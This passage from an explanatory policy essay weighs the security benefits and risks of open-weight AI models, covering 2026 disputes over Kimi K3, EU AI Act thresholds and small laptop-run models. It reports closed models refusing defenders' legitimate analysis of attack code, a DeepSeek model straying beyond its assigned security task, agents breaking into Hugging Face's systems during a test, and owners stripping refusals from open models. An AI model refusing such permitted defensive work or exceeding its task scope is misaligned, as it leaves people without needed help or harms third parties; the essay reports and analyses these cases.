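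The trial therefore weakens the case that open reasoning models of the o3 generation are dangerous in biology, but it is much weaker evidence about the open models of late 2026. Mathematical reasoning carries over to small models much better than factual knowledge does, which gives some further reassurance about them, at least when they can't search the web.

### What open weights do for defenders

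In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. According to CBS News, when Hugging Face investigated, closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable refused to help take apart the attackers' code because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack. The company turned to open models instead. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2, from China.

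This is only one case, and a closed developer could fix the problem by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do. But defenders have to apply to these programmes and wait for approval, which is little use to a small company in the middle of an attack. Defenders can also run an open model on their own machines, so they don't have to send stolen passwords or private files to anyone else.

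Low prices help defenders too. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 for each flaw it found in A Security's test, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85, though these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. Infosecurity Magazine adds that DeepSeek's model strayed from its assigned task more often than the others. This affects defenders more than attackers, because a company testing its own network doesn't want the model to break into somebody else's.

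Open release also helps safety research. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal workings and alter it. They can also repeat an experiment years later, which is impossible with a closed model once its developer has withdrawn it. AISI says some of its own research depends on access to weights. *Deep Ignorance* could hardly have tested resistance to fine-tuning without control of the weights, and independent researchers needed published weights to measure how easily safeguards can be removed from open models.

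Not all of these benefits require the most capable open model. Research into how models work can often use an older or weaker one. Defenders facing attackers with advanced AI have a stronger need for the latest models, and in their case the benefits and dangers of openness are hardest to separate.

### The policy dispute of 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July turned these arguments into a political dispute. A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build it, and Nvidia's chief disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against China, and the government was reportedly considering banning or restricting foreign open models (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump under pressure from all sides*). These complaints were mostly about chips, copying and competition, which are separate from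 the concern that Kimi K3 could help attackers.

In a letter to the administration on 22 July, 179 start-ups said that losing access to models available abroad would be "a tax on intelligence". In another letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models.

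The companies' strongest practical point is that a national ban can't remove a model from the rest of the world. An attacker abroad could still download Kimi K3 and use it against American targets, while American defenders would lose access to it. A ban could leave Chinese companies with fewer paying customers, and so perhaps less money to train the next model, but that would be a slow and indirect way to improve security.

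On 4 August, the White House told companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This is backwards for safety, because developers can fix or withdraw a closed model after a bad test result, but not an open one. The exemption matters less than it first appears, since the government can test an open model without its developer's help. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before its weights were due to be released, but they had no power to delay the release.

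By mid-October, the United States had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on its list of restricted foreign companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response, made up of bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. On 16 November, the government restricted foreign companies' remote access to advanced American chips (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models but does not affect weights that are already public. By the start of December, the government appears not to have placed any general restriction on open weights.

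The European Union's AI Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model's weights under a free and open licence, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or not. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

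Small reasoning models fall far below that line. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens needs:

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

This is about 7% of the threshold, and distilling a reasoning model into it would add very little. Even gpt-oss-120b was probably below the threshold. Its 2.1 million GPU-hours come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if each GPU managed 400 trillion operations a second. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, but the automatic test measures training compute, and distillation gives a small model abilities that were developed with someone else's compute.

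### Whether a smaller model is safer

Epoch AI estimates that models small enough to run on a single gaming GPU trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. The estimate concerns general ability, not hacking. If the same lag applies to hacking, then counting from OpenAI's announcements, open models of that size would reach High between August 2026 and February 2027, and Critical between March and September 2027. Defenders would have more time to prepare for these models than for the largest open ones.

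Governments can also regulate a large open model through the companies that host it. Kimi K3 is so big that most people will use it through a hosting company, and under Moonshot's licence, a company with annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model. Xu and Graham, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, point out that such agreements would give the American government a way to restrict the model's use. A hosting company can keep records and cut off a customer, much as a closed developer can. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

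The owner of a model that runs on a laptop can remove its refusals and make thousands of attempts at a task without anyone noticing, and laptops are too common to track. A small model is therefore more dangerous to release than a large one that is equally capable of causing harm. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High capability level if progress continues at a similar pace.

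OpenAI ran its worst-case fine-tuning only on gpt-oss-120b, because it is the more capable model. This should be enough to show roughly how much harm gpt-oss-20b could do, but more people can run gpt-oss-20b, because it fits on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. A developer deciding whether to release a future model of that size should set a lower limit on its dangerous abilities than for one that needs a data centre.
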